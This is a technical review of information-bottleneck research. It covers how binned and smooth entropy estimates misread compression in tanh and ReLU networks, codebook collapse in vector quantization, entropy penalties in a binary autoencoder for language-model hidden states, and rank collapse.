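The dispute began when *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported that networks compress their inputs without any penalty. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) describe the experiment in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*. The network had 12 inputs, hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh units, and two outputs. It learned to assign one of two labels to each of 4,096 binary patterns. At many points during training, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted every activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, then estimated how much information each layer carried about the label and about the input. In a network without randomness, the estimate for the input is the entropy of the layer's binned activations.

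Averaged over 50 runs, both quantities rose quickly at first. The binned entropy then fell slowly for most of training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that the network was discarding details irrelevant to the label. They attributed this to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. They also argued that discarding these details explains why networks generalize so well. If they were right, an entropy penalty would only strengthen what training already does.

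In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the result with tanh units and then trained the same network with ReLU units. ReLU has no upper limit, so they used 100 bins between the lowest and highest activations reached at any time in training. The binned entropy of the ReLU layers rose and never fell. On MNIST they replaced the bins with a smooth estimate based on distances between activations, and again found compression in tanh layers but not in ReLU layers.

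They explained the difference between tanh and ReLU networks with a single tanh unit that receives a standard Gaussian input multiplied by a weight. With 30 bins, a tiny weight keeps all activations in the two bins next to zero, and the binned entropy is 1 bit. A weight of 1 spreads them over the whole range, which gives about 4.9 bits. A very large weight pushes nearly all of them to −1 or 1, and the entropy drops back to 1 bit. The true mutual information between the unit's input and its activation is infinite at every nonzero weight. Since weights usually start small and grow, the binned entropy of a tanh network can rise and then fall during training. A ReLU unit sends half of its inputs to zero, but the other half spread over more and more bins as the weight grows.

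Saxe and colleagues spaced the bin edges evenly along the input to the tanh function instead of its output, which puts many narrow bins near −1 and 1. With these bins, most layers of the same kind of tanh network no longer compressed. When the bins were as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. Only the last and smallest layers fell below this, near the very end of training, when some activations had become too close to −1 or 1 for the computer to distinguish.

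Their other experiments count against the causal claims. Networks trained on the full dataset at every step compressed as much as networks trained on random batches. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed while overfitting, and a linear network generalized well without compressing.

One of their results is more encouraging for the idea behind an entropy penalty. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, only 30 of which mattered for the task. The network's information about the other 70 rose at first and then fell, while its information about the input as a whole did not fall. So a network can simplify its representation in the intended way without lowering the layer's total entropy.

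### What the bins were tracking

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) argued in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the original tanh network could not have been losing information. Tanh is strictly increasing, so almost every setting of the weights keeps all 4,096 patterns distinct. The true mutual information is therefore 12 bits throughout training, and any rise or fall in the estimate must come from the bins.

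They still thought the fall was meaningful. To find out what it meant, they trained networks with Gaussian noise added to every hidden unit, so that the mutual information was finite and could change. On MNIST, networks with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1 made about 50 errors on the validation images, the same as a network without noise.

Their simplest example is one tanh unit with four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only 3 belongs to the second class. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the four activations first move apart as the weight grows, and the unit carries almost 2 bits of information. Then two activations from the first class merge near −1, which leaves 1.5 bits, and when the third joins them, about 0.8 bits remain. With much more noise, the three activations of the first class are indistinguishable from the start, so the information only rises as the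 two classes separate. Whether the same training run shows compression therefore depends on the size of the noise, which has the same effect here as the width of the bins.

In the larger tanh network, the information in the last hidden layer rose until about epoch 28, as the activations spread out. They started to form clusters around epoch 80, and the information fell. Binned entropy followed the same trends when the bins were ten times as wide as the noise's standard deviation, although its values differed. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the rows of each weight matrix close to orthogonal, few units saturated, no tight clusters formed, and the compression almost disappeared. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it. A linear network also formed clusters and compressed, so saturation isn't the only cause.

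Some researchers have concluded that binned entropy measures how tightly activations cluster. Clustering is closer to what people want from an entropy penalty than a change of scale, because activations for inputs of the same class end up near each other. But binned entropy also falls if all the activations move towards zero together, so the entropy value alone can't distinguish clustering from a change of scale.

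In wide layers, the joint binned entropy may not respond to clustering either. Goldfeld and colleagues sorted the activations of an MNIST network into two bins per unit, one for negative values and one for positive. The joint entropy stayed close to its maximum of log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, in all layers throughout training, because nearly every image still had its own combination of bins. However, the entropies of individual units in the third layer fell gradually, and distances between images confirmed that classes were separating. So the bins can be too coarse to reveal much about any one unit while the layer as a whole has too many cells for the available data.

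Clustering and loss of information are also less closely linked than the early experiments suggested. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) trained about 500 networks of eight architectures on five datasets, with noise that kept the mutual information finite. Networks with low mutual information did not reliably have tight class clusters. The two properties were nonlinearly related, and the direction of the relationship reversed under some training settings. The paper illustrates one reason with a simple model in which either strong noise or tight clusters can make the mutual information low.

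### Rounding inside the network

Bins are normally used only for measurement, and the next layer still receives the exact activations. *Information Bottleneck*, by Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, examines networks that round their own activations. After each layer, the network rounds every activation to one of 256 equally spaced values between the layer's lowest and highest activation, and passes only the rounded values to the next layer. The discrete entropy of the rounded activations is therefore a property of the network, and one can compute it exactly for a given set of inputs.

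They trained the network from the original dispute 50 times with tanh units and 50 times with ReLU units. The output layer compressed in both versions. In the tanh version, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the information in the earlier layers stayed almost constant. None of the hidden layers in the ReLU version compressed.

This partly supports Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, because the compression in the last tanh layer was a real loss of information. But when Lorenzen and colleagues repeated the original measurement with 30 bins on networks without rounding, all the tanh layers appeared to compress, so most of that apparent compression must come from the coarse bins. The ReLU result supports Saxe and colleagues. Lorenzen and colleagues had hoped to settle the dispute but acknowledge that they did not, because whether a network compresses still depends on its architecture. Their experiments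 also don't show that compression improves generalization.

In further experiments with 32-bit activations, almost no information was lost between layers. With only 16 possible values per activation, the results resembled those from coarse bins, but the networks fitted the data less well. Coarse measurements therefore omit distinctions that the network needs to fit the data.

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) argue that the entropy is hard to estimate even with exact rounding. Eight units with 256 values each have about 10¹⁹ possible states, and a reliable estimate could take about 10³⁵ samples. This is a serious problem for the experiments on MNIST, whose images are a sample from a much larger population. It matters less for the original task, where the 4,096 patterns are all the possible inputs.

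To avoid the problem, they trained 375 networks with on/off hidden units and mostly measured layers of ten units or fewer. Most networks compressed, usually by at least 25% from their highest entropy. In one MNIST network, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of entropy, which suggests roughly one activation pattern per digit. The rank correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86 depending on the task and the architecture, so lower entropy did not always go with higher accuracy.

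The entropy of the on/off networks was often highest in the first epoch, whereas the binned entropy of ordinary networks usually starts low and rises. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that ordinary networks start low because their initial weights are small, which makes their activations small enough to occupy only a few bins. If so, part of the early rise only reflects activations growing to occupy more bins, the reverse of the shrinking example.

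### Fixed and adaptive bins

One remedy is to fit the bins to the activations. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) reports that the highest activation in a ReLU network can differ by a factor of up to 100 between layers and epochs. With one set of bins for the whole training run, as in Saxe and colleagues' experiment, all the activations of some layers can fall into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues chose new bins for every layer and epoch, so that each bin contained the same number of distinct activation values.

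Some ReLU networks now showed compression. Others with the same architecture but different initial weights did not, and in some networks compression came before fitting. Averaged over 50 initializations, these differences mostly cancelled out. A penalty on squared weights made the ReLU networks compress strongly. Accuracy correlated significantly with compression in the output layer, but not with compression in the hidden layers. The networks were small, and Chelombiev and colleagues say they did not derive their estimator rigorously.

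Each choice of bins hides something:

- Bins fixed in advance hide differences between small activations, and they turn a change of scale into a change of entropy. They make sense if the later layers really can't use differences smaller than a bin, for example because of noise.
- Bins of equal width between a layer's lowest and highest activation remove the effect of a common scale. But one very large activation stretches the range and can push all the others into a single bin.
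- Bins with equal numbers of activations remove this problem, but they can hide clustering. Applied to a single unit with distinct activations, 30 such bins always give log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits, whether the activations spread evenly or form two tight clusters. For a whole layer, the entropy can still change with the combinations of bins that occur.

The last kind would be useless as a training penalty for a single unit, because its value is constant. When measuring a trained network, it makes sense to report the entropy for several bin widths, along with the spread of the activations.

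### Gradients through bins

Entropy computed with hard bins can't guide gradient descent, for the same reason that exact Shannon entropy can't. Moving an activation from 0.32 to 0.33 leaves it in the same bin of width 0.1, so the entropy doesn't change and the gradient is zero. Adding this entropy to the loss would therefore have no effect on training.

Smooth substitutes give each activation a partial share in several bins, or replace the bins with distances. The estimate that Saxe and colleagues used on MNIST is of the second kind. For N inputs with activation vectors z₁, z₂, …, it is

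−(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)]

where σ takes the place of the bin width. They used it only for measurement, but it has a gradient and could serve as a penalty. For two inputs whose activations are 3σ apart, it gives 0.98 bits. If the network shrinks the activations tenfold, it gives 0.03 bits.

The gradient is strongest when the two activations are about 1.2σ apart, and roughly 20,000 times weaker when they are 5σ apart. The penalty therefore pulls together only inputs that are already close if a layer's activations are large relative to σ, which could produce useful clusters, but it pulls all inputs together if the activations are small. In both cases, shrinking all the activations by a common factor lowers the estimate, and the smooth version, unlike hard bins, has a gradient that pushes the activations to shrink.

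The alternative is to keep the hard steps and change the gradient. Nothnagel and Geiger's on/off units output 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. The backward pass treats the step as the identity function for inputs between −1 and 1 and sets the gradient to zero outside that range. Because the next layer receives only the on/off values, merging two states destroys information, and the task loss can counteract the penalty if the task needs that information. However, the gradient used in training is no longer the gradient of the function the network computes. A unit whose inputs all lie outside the range receives no gradient, even if a different threshold would lower the loss.

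## Discrete codes that say nothing about the input

If a layer passes on a discrete code instead of its real-valued activations, what the later layers receive has a true Shannon entropy, which doesn't depend on a choice of bin width. A network that shrinks its activations until they all share one code actually loses the information they carried. But the entropy is lowest, at zero, when the network gives every input the same code. Networks often drift toward this solution even without an entropy penalty, and many methods for training discrete codes include a term that raises the entropy.

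### From activations to codes

Vector quantization uses a codebook, here a learned list of K vectors e₁, …, e_K. As *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) defines it, the network finds the vector closest to its activations z,

c = the index k for which ‖z − eₖ‖² is smallest

and passes on e_c in place of z. The entropy of the code C can't exceed log₂ K bits.

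The codebook determines which differences between inputs the code preserves. In the four-input example, the activations are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the label Y depends on the sign of the first unit.

| Codebook | H(C) | I(Y;C) |
|---|---|---|
| the four activation vectors themselves | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
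| (0, 0) | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Thresholding is an alternative that needs no stored list. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether its input is above a threshold, so d units give 2^d possible codes.

Like the on/off units described earlier, both operations need a substitute gradient. The usual one is the straight-through estimator, which computes the backward pass as if the lookup had returned z unchanged. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, write the output as z + sg(e_c − z), where sg marks a quantity treated as constant when computing gradients. This gives the codebook no gradient, so training adds a codebook loss that moves the chosen vector towards the activations and a commitment loss that moves the activations towards the chosen vector.

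The method became popular with the VQ-VAE, an image model from 2017, and most of the evidence still comes from images and speech. It also works inside language models. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) fine-tuned models with 21 million and 410 million parameters so that their hidden layers passed on discrete codes, and the models still predicted text well.

### One code for every input

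With cross-entropy as the task loss and ideal later layers, the penalized loss from the first section becomes, in bits,

H(Y) − I(Y;C) + λH(C)

The information that the code carries about the label can't exceed the code's entropy, H(C). *UniCode²* (2025) uses this limit to argue against low-entropy codebooks. The total loss, including the entropy penalty λH(C), is therefore at least H(Y) − (1 − λ)H(C). If λ is 1 or more, no code has a lower loss than a constant code, whose loss is H(Y).

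For smaller λ, the constant code is usually a poor solution. With ten equally frequent classes that the input fully determines, and λ = 0.01, the total loss is 0.033 bits for a code that identifies the class and 3.3 bits for a constant code. This is an improvement on differential entropy, where shrinking the representation lowered the loss without limit at the same λ. The margin is narrower when the labels are noisy. If there are two equally frequent labels and two kinds of input, each of which predicts its label correctly 90% of the time, distinguishing the inputs lowers the task loss by 0.53 bits but adds an entropy penalty of λ bits. The constant code therefore has the lower total loss when λ exceeds 0.53.

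With some tasks, the codes can become uninformative at any λ. *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) trains a speech encoder without labels. A "student" network sees speech with parts masked out and predicts the codes that a "teacher" network, a slowly updated average of past students, assigns to the unmasked speech. If the teacher gives every moment of speech the same code, the student can predict it perfectly and the loss is zero. The targets come from the network itself, so discarding information about the speech makes the task easier.

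### Why unused codes stay unused

Codebook collapse occurs when a network uses only a small part of its codebook during training. It can happen even when using more codes would lower the loss, because a code that no input selects cannot come back into use.

Suppose a layer has one unit and two codes, at 1 and 3. Input A has activation 1 and input B has activation 3. An update made for A lowers both activations by 1.2, to −0.2 and 1.8. (Real steps are smaller.) The code at 1 is now the nearest to both, so the codebook loss moves it to their average, 0.8. The other code stays at 3 because neither activation is assigned to it. The midpoint between the codes is now 1.9, so B is still assigned to the lower code, and the commitment loss pulls B's activation further down.

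Lu and colleagues consider this encoder drift the basic cause of collapse. If so, larger batches should help, because more codes are updated before the encoder moves. In their experiments with a standard VQ-VAE and 64 codes, image reconstructions improved as batch size increased. *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices* (2025) points out that the codebook loss does not prevent collapse, because it only moves codes that inputs have selected.

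An entropy penalty would make the problem worse. Moving inputs from rare codes to common ones lowers the penalty, and each input moved lowers it more as the rare code gets rarer.

### Two entropies that pull in opposite directions

To counteract collapse, a loss has to distinguish a code that is predictable because it depends on the input from one that is predictable because it never changes. Let q(c|x) be the probability that input x gets code c, and q̄(c) the average of this over all inputs. The information that the code carries about the input is

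I(X;C) = Σ p(x) q(c|x) log₂ [q(c|x) / q̄(c)]

with the sum running over inputs and codes. Splitting the logarithm gives

I(X;C) = H(C) − H(C|X)

The first term, the marginal entropy, measures how evenly the network uses its codes across the dataset. The second, the conditional entropy, measures how uncertain the code is for a given input.

A hard lookup assigns each input X exactly one code C, so H(C|X) = 0 and I(X;C) = H(C). *A Theoretically-Grounded Codebook for Digital Semantic Communications* (2025) concludes from this that one should raise the entropy of the codes. Each bit of entropy that a penalty removes from a deterministic code also removes a bit of information about the input, whether or not the task needs it. For codes with some randomness, *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 2000) distinguishes the information rate from the entropy of the codebook,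 and states that the entropy "normally is not what we want to minimize".

In training, q usually comes from soft assignments, which replace the hard lookup with shares that depend on distance:

q(c|x) ∝ exp(−τ‖z − e_c‖²)

where τ sets how sharply the shares favour the nearest code. Unlike the hard lookup, these have a useful gradient. With four inputs and four codes, three extreme cases are possible:

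| Assignment | Marginal entropy | Conditional entropy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| each input has its own code | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| all inputs have the same code | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| every input is spread evenly over all codes | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Lowering only the conditional entropy doesn't distinguish the first case from the second. Raising only the marginal entropy doesn't distinguish the first from the third. A plain penalty on the marginal entropy prefers the second case to both of the others. The usual remedy is therefore to minimize

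(conditional entropy) − γ × (marginal entropy)

where γ is a positive weight. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Spherical Leech Quantization for Visual Tokenization and Generation*, describe the geometry: the first term pushes activations away from the boundaries between codes, and the second favours an even division of the inputs among them.

The two terms aren't equally important in practice. *Image and Video Tokenization with Binary Spherical Quantization* (2024) removed one part of the loss at a time from an image model with binary codes. Without the marginal term, the model used only 13.3% of its codes on the validation images and reconstructed them much less well. Removing the conditional term made little difference. This is probably because the decoder receives the hard code, so the reconstruction loss already discourages codes that carry no information about the image.

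The conditional term also has a degenerate solution, in which the network scales up its activations and codebook together without changing any input's hard code. Suppose the squared distances from an activation vector to two codes are 1 and 2, and τ = 1. The shares are 0.73 and 0.27, with an entropy of 0.84 bits. If the network multiplies both its activations and its codebook by 3, the squared distances become 9 and 18, and the entropy falls to 0.002 bits. Higuchi and colleagues avoid this by normalizing the activations and fixing the length of every code vector at one. They also apply the two entropy terms only to the teacher, so the gradients adjust the codes but never reach the encoder. This protects the encoder from the penalty but also prevents the penalty from directly simplifying the encoder's representation.

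A high I(X;C) for each code doesn't guarantee that a set of codes is informative. If an image model gives each patch its own code, the codes of different patches may duplicate each other. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) treats this as a separate "structural" collapse and adds a loss term that preserves the geometry of the teacher's features.

### How common collapse is, and what prevents it

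Lu and colleagues trained image autoencoders on 30,000 celebrity photographs, using 64-dimensional code vectors and codebooks of different sizes. They measured reconstruction quality by rFID, which compares the statistics of reconstructed and original images. A lower rFID is better.

| Method | Share of 1,024 codes used | rFID | Share of 8,912 codes used | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-FC | 3% | 25.77 | under 1% | 26.00 |
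| VQVAE2 | 57% | 36.91 | 28% | 25.87 |
| SimVQ | 100% | 17.77 | 100% | 14.37 |
| NS-VQ | 100% | 17.44 | 100% | 14.01 |
| TransVQ | 100% | 17.60 | 100% | 13.70 |

VQGAN-FC used about 30 of its 1,024 codes, which limits the entropy to about 5 bits instead of 10. SimVQ, TransVQ and NS-VQ all move codes that no input has selected. SimVQ passes the codebook through a linear map and trains the map, so one update shifts every code. Lu and colleagues propose the other two methods. TransVQ does the same as SimVQ but with a small transformer, and NS-VQ pulls unselected codes towards the current activations, more weakly the farther away they are.

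Older remedies are simpler. SoundStream, an audio codec from 2021, replaced rarely used codes with random vectors from the current batch. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) resets inactive codes to averages of recent activations. This spread the assignments over more codes and lowered the reconstruction error. Reducing the code vectors from 64 dimensions to 16, while enlarging the codebook to compensate, had the same effects.

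Large codebooks are still hard to use fully. On the ImageNet photo dataset, *Generalized Radius and Integrated Codebook Transforms for Differentiable Vector Quantization* (2026) reports 52% dead codes for a common baseline and 9% for its own method. In *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization* (2025), a model with 262,000 codes used 20% of them when a small ordinary network transformed the codebook, and all of them when the network was designed for the purpose. Whether a remedy is needed also depends on the task. In *Training-Free Vector Quantization via Gaussian VAEs* (2025), a codebook trained without a usage penalty collapsed at 0.5 bits per pixel but not at 1.

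Full usage doesn't guarantee a good code. One older method in Lu and colleagues' comparison used all 64 of its codes and had an rFID of 159, while VQGAN-FC used 66% and had an rFID of 24. In *Scalable Training*, a change to the training schedule reduced one model's usage from 100% to 53% but improved its rFID from 2.10 to 1.52.

A code also counts as used even if only a few inputs select it. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) compares two codebooks with 100% usage, one with a perplexity of 10.00 and the other with a perplexity of 1.02. Perplexity, the effective number of codes, is two to the power of the entropy in bits, so the second codebook has an entropy of about 0.03 bits. The paper recommends reporting both usage and perplexity.

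With binary codes, some bits can end up with the same value for every input. *Towards Multi-Task Multi-Modal Models* (2024) found that this can happen when the data are too simple for the number of bits, and that the two-part entropy term keeps all the bits active. In *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication* (2026), each bit had an average entropy of about 0.9 out of 1. Bits that were copies of each other could have the same entropy, but then removing some of them would not affect performance. Instead, the score on an image retrieval task fell from 46.0 with 128 bits kept to 43.7 with 64 and 40.4 with 32.

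Some methods place their codes geometrically. Finite scalar quantization squeezes each unit into a fixed range and rounds it, so every code covers an equal volume. Zhao and colleagues give this as the reason it needs no entropy term. Their own method also works without an entropy term, and uses 196,560 fixed points spread very evenly over a sphere in 24 dimensions. But codes with equal volumes are used equally often only if the activations fill the space evenly. An entropy penalty would reward the encoder for moving all its activations into one code's cell, however well the cells were arranged.

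All this work has the opposite aim to an entropy penalty. An image compressor that uses only 30 of its 1,024 codes wastes capacity, but a network that performs its task equally well with 30 codes has become simpler. The number of unused codes therefore doesn't show whether the result is degenerate. That depends on what information the remaining codes carry about the input and the task. Another way to get few concepts is to set the number of codes, K, to a small value, which caps the entropy at log₂ K, and then encourage the network to use all K codes. This avoids rewarding a constant code, but one has to guess the right number of concepts.

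### The Binary Autoencoder

The Binary Autoencoder of Cho and colleagues does minimize the entropy of a discrete code. It takes a hidden state h of d numbers from a language model, applies a linear map to get 4d numbers, and turns each into 1 if it is zero or more and into 0 otherwise. A second linear map reconstructs h from these bits:

ĥ = step(hW_in)W_out + b

The backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, in place of the slope of the step. The encoder adds no constant before the threshold, so multiplying h by any positive number does not change its code.

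The loss has three parts: the reconstruction error, 10⁻⁷ times the summed entropies of the units over a batch of 512, and 10⁻⁷ times the summed absolute covariances between units. By default, training lasts 2,000 epochs, and the entropy term is off for the first 500 so that the autoencoder can find a useful code before there is pressure to simplify it.

These weights help explain why the code doesn't collapse. The entropies are at most about 1,000 bits, so a constant code would reduce the weighted penalty by no more than 0.0001. The reconstruction error late in training is typically between 0.001 and 0.01, and a constant code would presumably raise it by much more than 0.0001. The penalty still has an effect. In a compression experiment on four layers of Llama 3.2-1B, a small open language model, Cho and colleagues compared weights of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on both terms. The larger weights gave smaller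 files in every layer, for example 178 instead of 270 megabytes in layer 14, but preserved the directions of the original vectors less accurately.

#### The test with a known answer

To check the entropy estimate, Cho and colleagues chose r perpendicular directions in a 2,048-dimensional space and generated 65,536 vectors, each the sum of a random subset of these directions. An independent coin flip decided whether to include each direction, so the true entropy is r bits. They tried values of r from 0 to 512, with somewhat larger weights than usual (5 × 10⁻⁷ for the entropy and 10⁻⁶ for the covariance). The estimates were close to r with the penalty and too high without it.

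The test shows that the penalty can remove redundant bits without removing necessary ones, but it is an easy case because on/off directions are exactly what the autoencoder can express. A list of 65,536 vectors can't have more than 16 bits of joint entropy. The estimates above 16 bits are correct for the process that generated the vectors, but only because its coin flips are independent. A language model's hidden states may not have this independence.

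Cho and colleagues also used the estimate on real hidden states. In Llama 3.2-1B, the entropy at a given position rose with the number of preceding tokens (words or pieces of words) and then levelled off, at a higher value in deeper layers. In a sentiment task, the entropy fell as they put more solved examples in the prompt. They suggest that models learn from such examples by removing irrelevant information. But they trained a separate autoencoder for each condition, so differences in entropy could partly reflect how much of the hidden state each autoencoder captured.

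#### The missing term

The printed entropy formula leaves out the term −(1 − x) log₂(1 − x) for a unit that is on for a fraction x of the batch. The appendices refer to the formula without correcting it.

| Share of inputs for which the unit is on | Printed formula | Full entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 0.50 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 90% | 0.14 bits | 0.47 bits |

With one unit per direction, the printed formula would give an estimate of r/2 in the synthetic test, not r. The reported match with r suggests that the experiments included the missing term, although the printed formula could also give r with two units per direction.

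The difference matters to anyone who implements the method from the paper. The full entropy is highest at 50%, so lowering it pushes units that are on less often than that towards always off, and units that are on more often towards always on. The printed formula peaks at about 37%, so it would push a unit that is on 45% of the time towards always on. It also gives a smaller penalty to a unit that is on 90% of the time than to one that is on 10% of the time, although Cho and colleagues wanted to suppress units that are on too often.

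#### More features, lower scores

Cho and colleagues compared their method with several sparse autoencoders, including a "top-k" version that keeps the 15 largest activations for each token. Each autoencoder had 8,192 features. For each feature, they used GPT-4.1 to describe what five strongly activating tokens had in common, and then to judge whether each of up to eight further tokens fitted that description. The score is the share of these further tokens that fitted. The table shows the results for two layers of Llama 3.2-1B.

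| Layer | Method | Active features | Features with a score above zero | Average score of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Top-k | 3,417 | 2,684 | 0.452 |
| 11 | Binary Autoencoder | 5,464 | 4,140 | 0.382 |
| 14 | Top-k | 2,702 | 2,004 | 0.418 |
| 14 | Binary Autoencoder | 6,120 | 3,971 | 0.323 |

The Binary Autoencoder has many more active features, but their average score is lower. The top-k version also has more active features in layer 5 (3,531 against 3,012).

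Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the complex features their method also finds, which a description of individual tokens can't capture. Their examples of features with a score of zero include fragments of words and function words in similar contexts. They add that the best 3,500 features in layer 11 have an average score of 0.574. This comparison is unfair, because they dropped the worst features of their own method but not those of the others. Multiplying the number of active features by the average score is fairer and still favours the Binary Autoencoder, by 2,087 to 1,544 in layer 11.

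Some of the extra features may be parts of a single quantity. An on/off unit can't represent how large a quantity is, so the autoencoder needs several units to do it, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. When they decoded the bits in groups of four, as numbers with 16 levels, the reconstruction error in layer 11 fell by 40% and the number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841. The comparison also doesn't include a binary autoencoder trained without the entropy penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the result is due to the penalty and how much to the use of bits.

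### Information hidden in magnitudes

An entropy penalty on whether units are on or off covers the whole representation only if the units cannot vary in any other way. Suppose a unit takes the values 0 to 15 equally often. It carries 4 bits of information, but its on/off entropy is only 0.34 bits because it is off for just one input in 16. If the network adds 1 to all the unit's values, the unit is always on and its on/off entropy is zero. It still carries 4 bits, and the next layer can subtract the 1 through its bias. The grouped bits in Cho and colleagues' experiment also form numbers with 16 levels, but there the penalty applies to all four bits, so it covers all the variation in those numbers.

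In a sparse autoencoder, a feature's magnitude can carry different information from whether the feature is active. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a feature in a small language model that responds to documentation in Python code when strongly active and to a wide range of other text when weakly active. To remove the information in the magnitudes, they set all active features to 1. Another language model could then explain the features better on average, but the reconstructions became worse.

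Some binary features were active on very many tokens, one on more than half, and these were hard to interpret. No ordinary feature was active on more than 10% of tokens. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder had moved the content of weak activations into these frequent features. When they weighted the scores by how often each feature was active, the advantage of binary features disappeared in the smaller of their two models, though it remained in a single run with the larger one. They don't recommend the method for most purposes. They limited the number of active features per token but did not penalize entropy. A full entropy penalty would count a whole bit for a feature that is active half the time, so it should discourage this solution.

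They also saw collapse when they trained binary sparse autoencoders with Adam, the most common optimizer. Nearly all the features went unused, so they had to switch to a different optimizer.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) directly tests whether a network relies on the exact magnitudes of its activations. It replaces each unit's activation with one of two values, the average of its low activations or the average of its high ones, and measures how much the task loss rises. If the loss barely rises, the exact magnitudes didn't matter. Among models of the same total size, the loss rose less in those with more nonzero weights, although their circuits were larger. Making a network sparser may therefore increase its reliance on exact magnitudes.

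This degenerate solution is ruled out only if the later layers receive only the code. The Binary Autoencoder's decoder meets this condition, but the language model it analyses does not, because that model's later layers still use the original hidden states. A low entropy therefore describes only the reconstruction, not any information in the hidden states that the reconstruction leaves out.

Placing the code inside the network isn't always enough either. Some of the autoencoders that Quirke and colleagues trained have a linear "skip" path from input to output, which carries real-valued information past the bits. A transformer's residual stream can do the same if only one block's output is discrete. With soft assignments, if the next layer receives the shares themselves, it can distinguish 0.9 and 0.1 from 0.8 and 0.2, even though the nearest code is the same.

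## Collapse onto a few directions

Shrinking all the activations by the same factor doesn't change spectral entropy, but squeezing them towards a single line through the origin brings it close to zero, and it is exactly zero when they all lie on that line. This concentration is called rank collapse, and people usually track it with the effective rank.

*Drive vs. Decay* (2026) recommends effective rank because it detects "soft collapse", in which a representation has full rank but nearly all its energy is in a few directions. Papers define effective rank differently, so their values may not be comparable. *Deep Tabular Representation Corrector* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes the shares from the singular values, which are the square roots of the energies. In the four-input example, the singular values are in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives an effective rank of 1.89 instead of 1.65.

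### Two nearly identical units

Suppose a layer has two Gaussian units with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Their joint differential entropy is

h(Z) = log₂(2πe) + ½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

The principal directions are the sum and the difference of the two units, with energy shares of (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2. For ρ = 0.999 the shares are 0.9995 and 0.0005.

| Measure | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.999 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
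| Differential entropy of each unit | 2.05 bits | 2.05 bits | 2.05 bits |
| Joint differential entropy | 4.09 bits | −0.39 bits | −∞ |
| Spectral entropy | 1 bit | 0.006 bits | 0 bits |
| Effective rank | 2 | 1.004 | 1 |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.999 lowers the joint differential entropy by about 4.5 bits and removes more than 99% of the spectral entropy. A penalty on the sum of the units' entropies would not change, and the covariance penalty in the Binary Autoencoder would increase.

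This change makes the layer harder to interpret. Each unit could previously represent its own distinction, but now the two units respond to almost the same inputs, so anyone who inspects them one at a time will find the same feature twice. The second distinction is still encoded in the small difference between their responses.

### Squeezed or gone

To see what the next layer can recover, start with two independent units U₁ and U₂ of variance 1 and mix them:

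Z₁ = 1.000 U₁ + 0.022 U₂
Z₂ = 1.000 U₁ − 0.022 U₂

This gives the correlation of 0.999 (with coefficients rounded to three places). A linear layer that reads Z₁ and Z₂ can recover U₁ by halving their sum and U₂ by multiplying their difference by about 22.4. Because the mixing is invertible, the network loses no information without noise, and its outputs can stay exactly the same.

At ρ = 1 the two units are equal, and no later layer can recover U₂. The penalty is nearly the same as in the previous case. Shrinking U₂ to a share of 0.0005 lowers the spectral entropy by 0.994 bits, and deleting it lowers the entropy by only another 0.006. With λ = 0.01, this last step reduces the total loss by 0.00006 bits. If U₂ helps the task by more than that, the best solution keeps U₂ but makes it small.

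The effect is more extreme in a wide layer. Suppose one of 768 directions has 99% of the energy and the other 767 share the remaining 1% equally. The spectral entropy is then 0.18 bits and the effective rank is 1.13, although the layer may be using all 768 directions. To give all the directions equal influence, the next layer would need weights about 275 times larger for the small directions than for the large one.

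Whether a squeezed direction survives in practice depends first on numerical precision. Between 1 and 2, 32-bit floating-point numbers are spaced about 10⁻⁷ apart. The standard deviation of Z₁ − Z₂ is 0.045, which is several hundred thousand of these steps, so rounding hardly affects the difference. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training large models, the steps are 1/128, and the standard deviation is only about six steps. At a correlation of 0.99999 it would be about half a step, and rounding would erase most of U₂.

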